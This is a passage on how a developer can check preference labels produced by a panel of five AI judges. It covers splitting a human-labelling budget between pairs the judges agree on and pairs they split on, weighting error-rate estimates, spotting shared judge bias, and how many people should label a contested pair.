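Checking only split pairs finds the most mistakes per label, but gives the developer no information about the other 600 pairs. A developer who assumed those were correct would estimate an error rate of 14% instead of 20%, and would miss 60 of the 200 mistakes. All five judges make these 60 mistakes, so the model is especially likely to learn them.

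A random sample can also reveal contested items that the judges agree on. Five similar AI judges may vote 5 to 0 on a pair that divides users 60 to 40, and selecting items by the judges' disagreement would miss it.

The even division is a reasonable starting point. To estimate the overall error rate, the developer must weight the two kinds of pair by how common they are. In this example, people would disagree with the panel on about 55 of the 200 pairs, or 27.5%, but this figure is too high because the sample contains too many split pairs. The weighted rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35% = 20%. The extra split pairs should be chosen at random from all 400. Choosing those with the highest risk scores would find more mistakes, but would overstate how common mistakes are among split pairs.

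The first results can guide the next round of labelling. If people agree with the panel on all 60 unanimous pairs, the error rate among such pairs is probably below 5%, and more of the next budget can go to pairs on which the judges disagreed. If people disagree with the panel on six or more, the judges probably share a bias, and the developer should look for what those pairs have in common before buying more labels.

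Three people per pair are too few to settle a contested item. If users divide 60 to 40, most of a random group of three will favour the less popular answer 35% of the time. When the aim is to preserve the split, the developer could spend the 300 labels for the extra split pairs on 50 pairs with six labels each. Five people would label each pair, and one of them would label it again a week later. The developer would learn less about how often the panel is wrong, but more about whether the people who disagree with it hold a lasting view.
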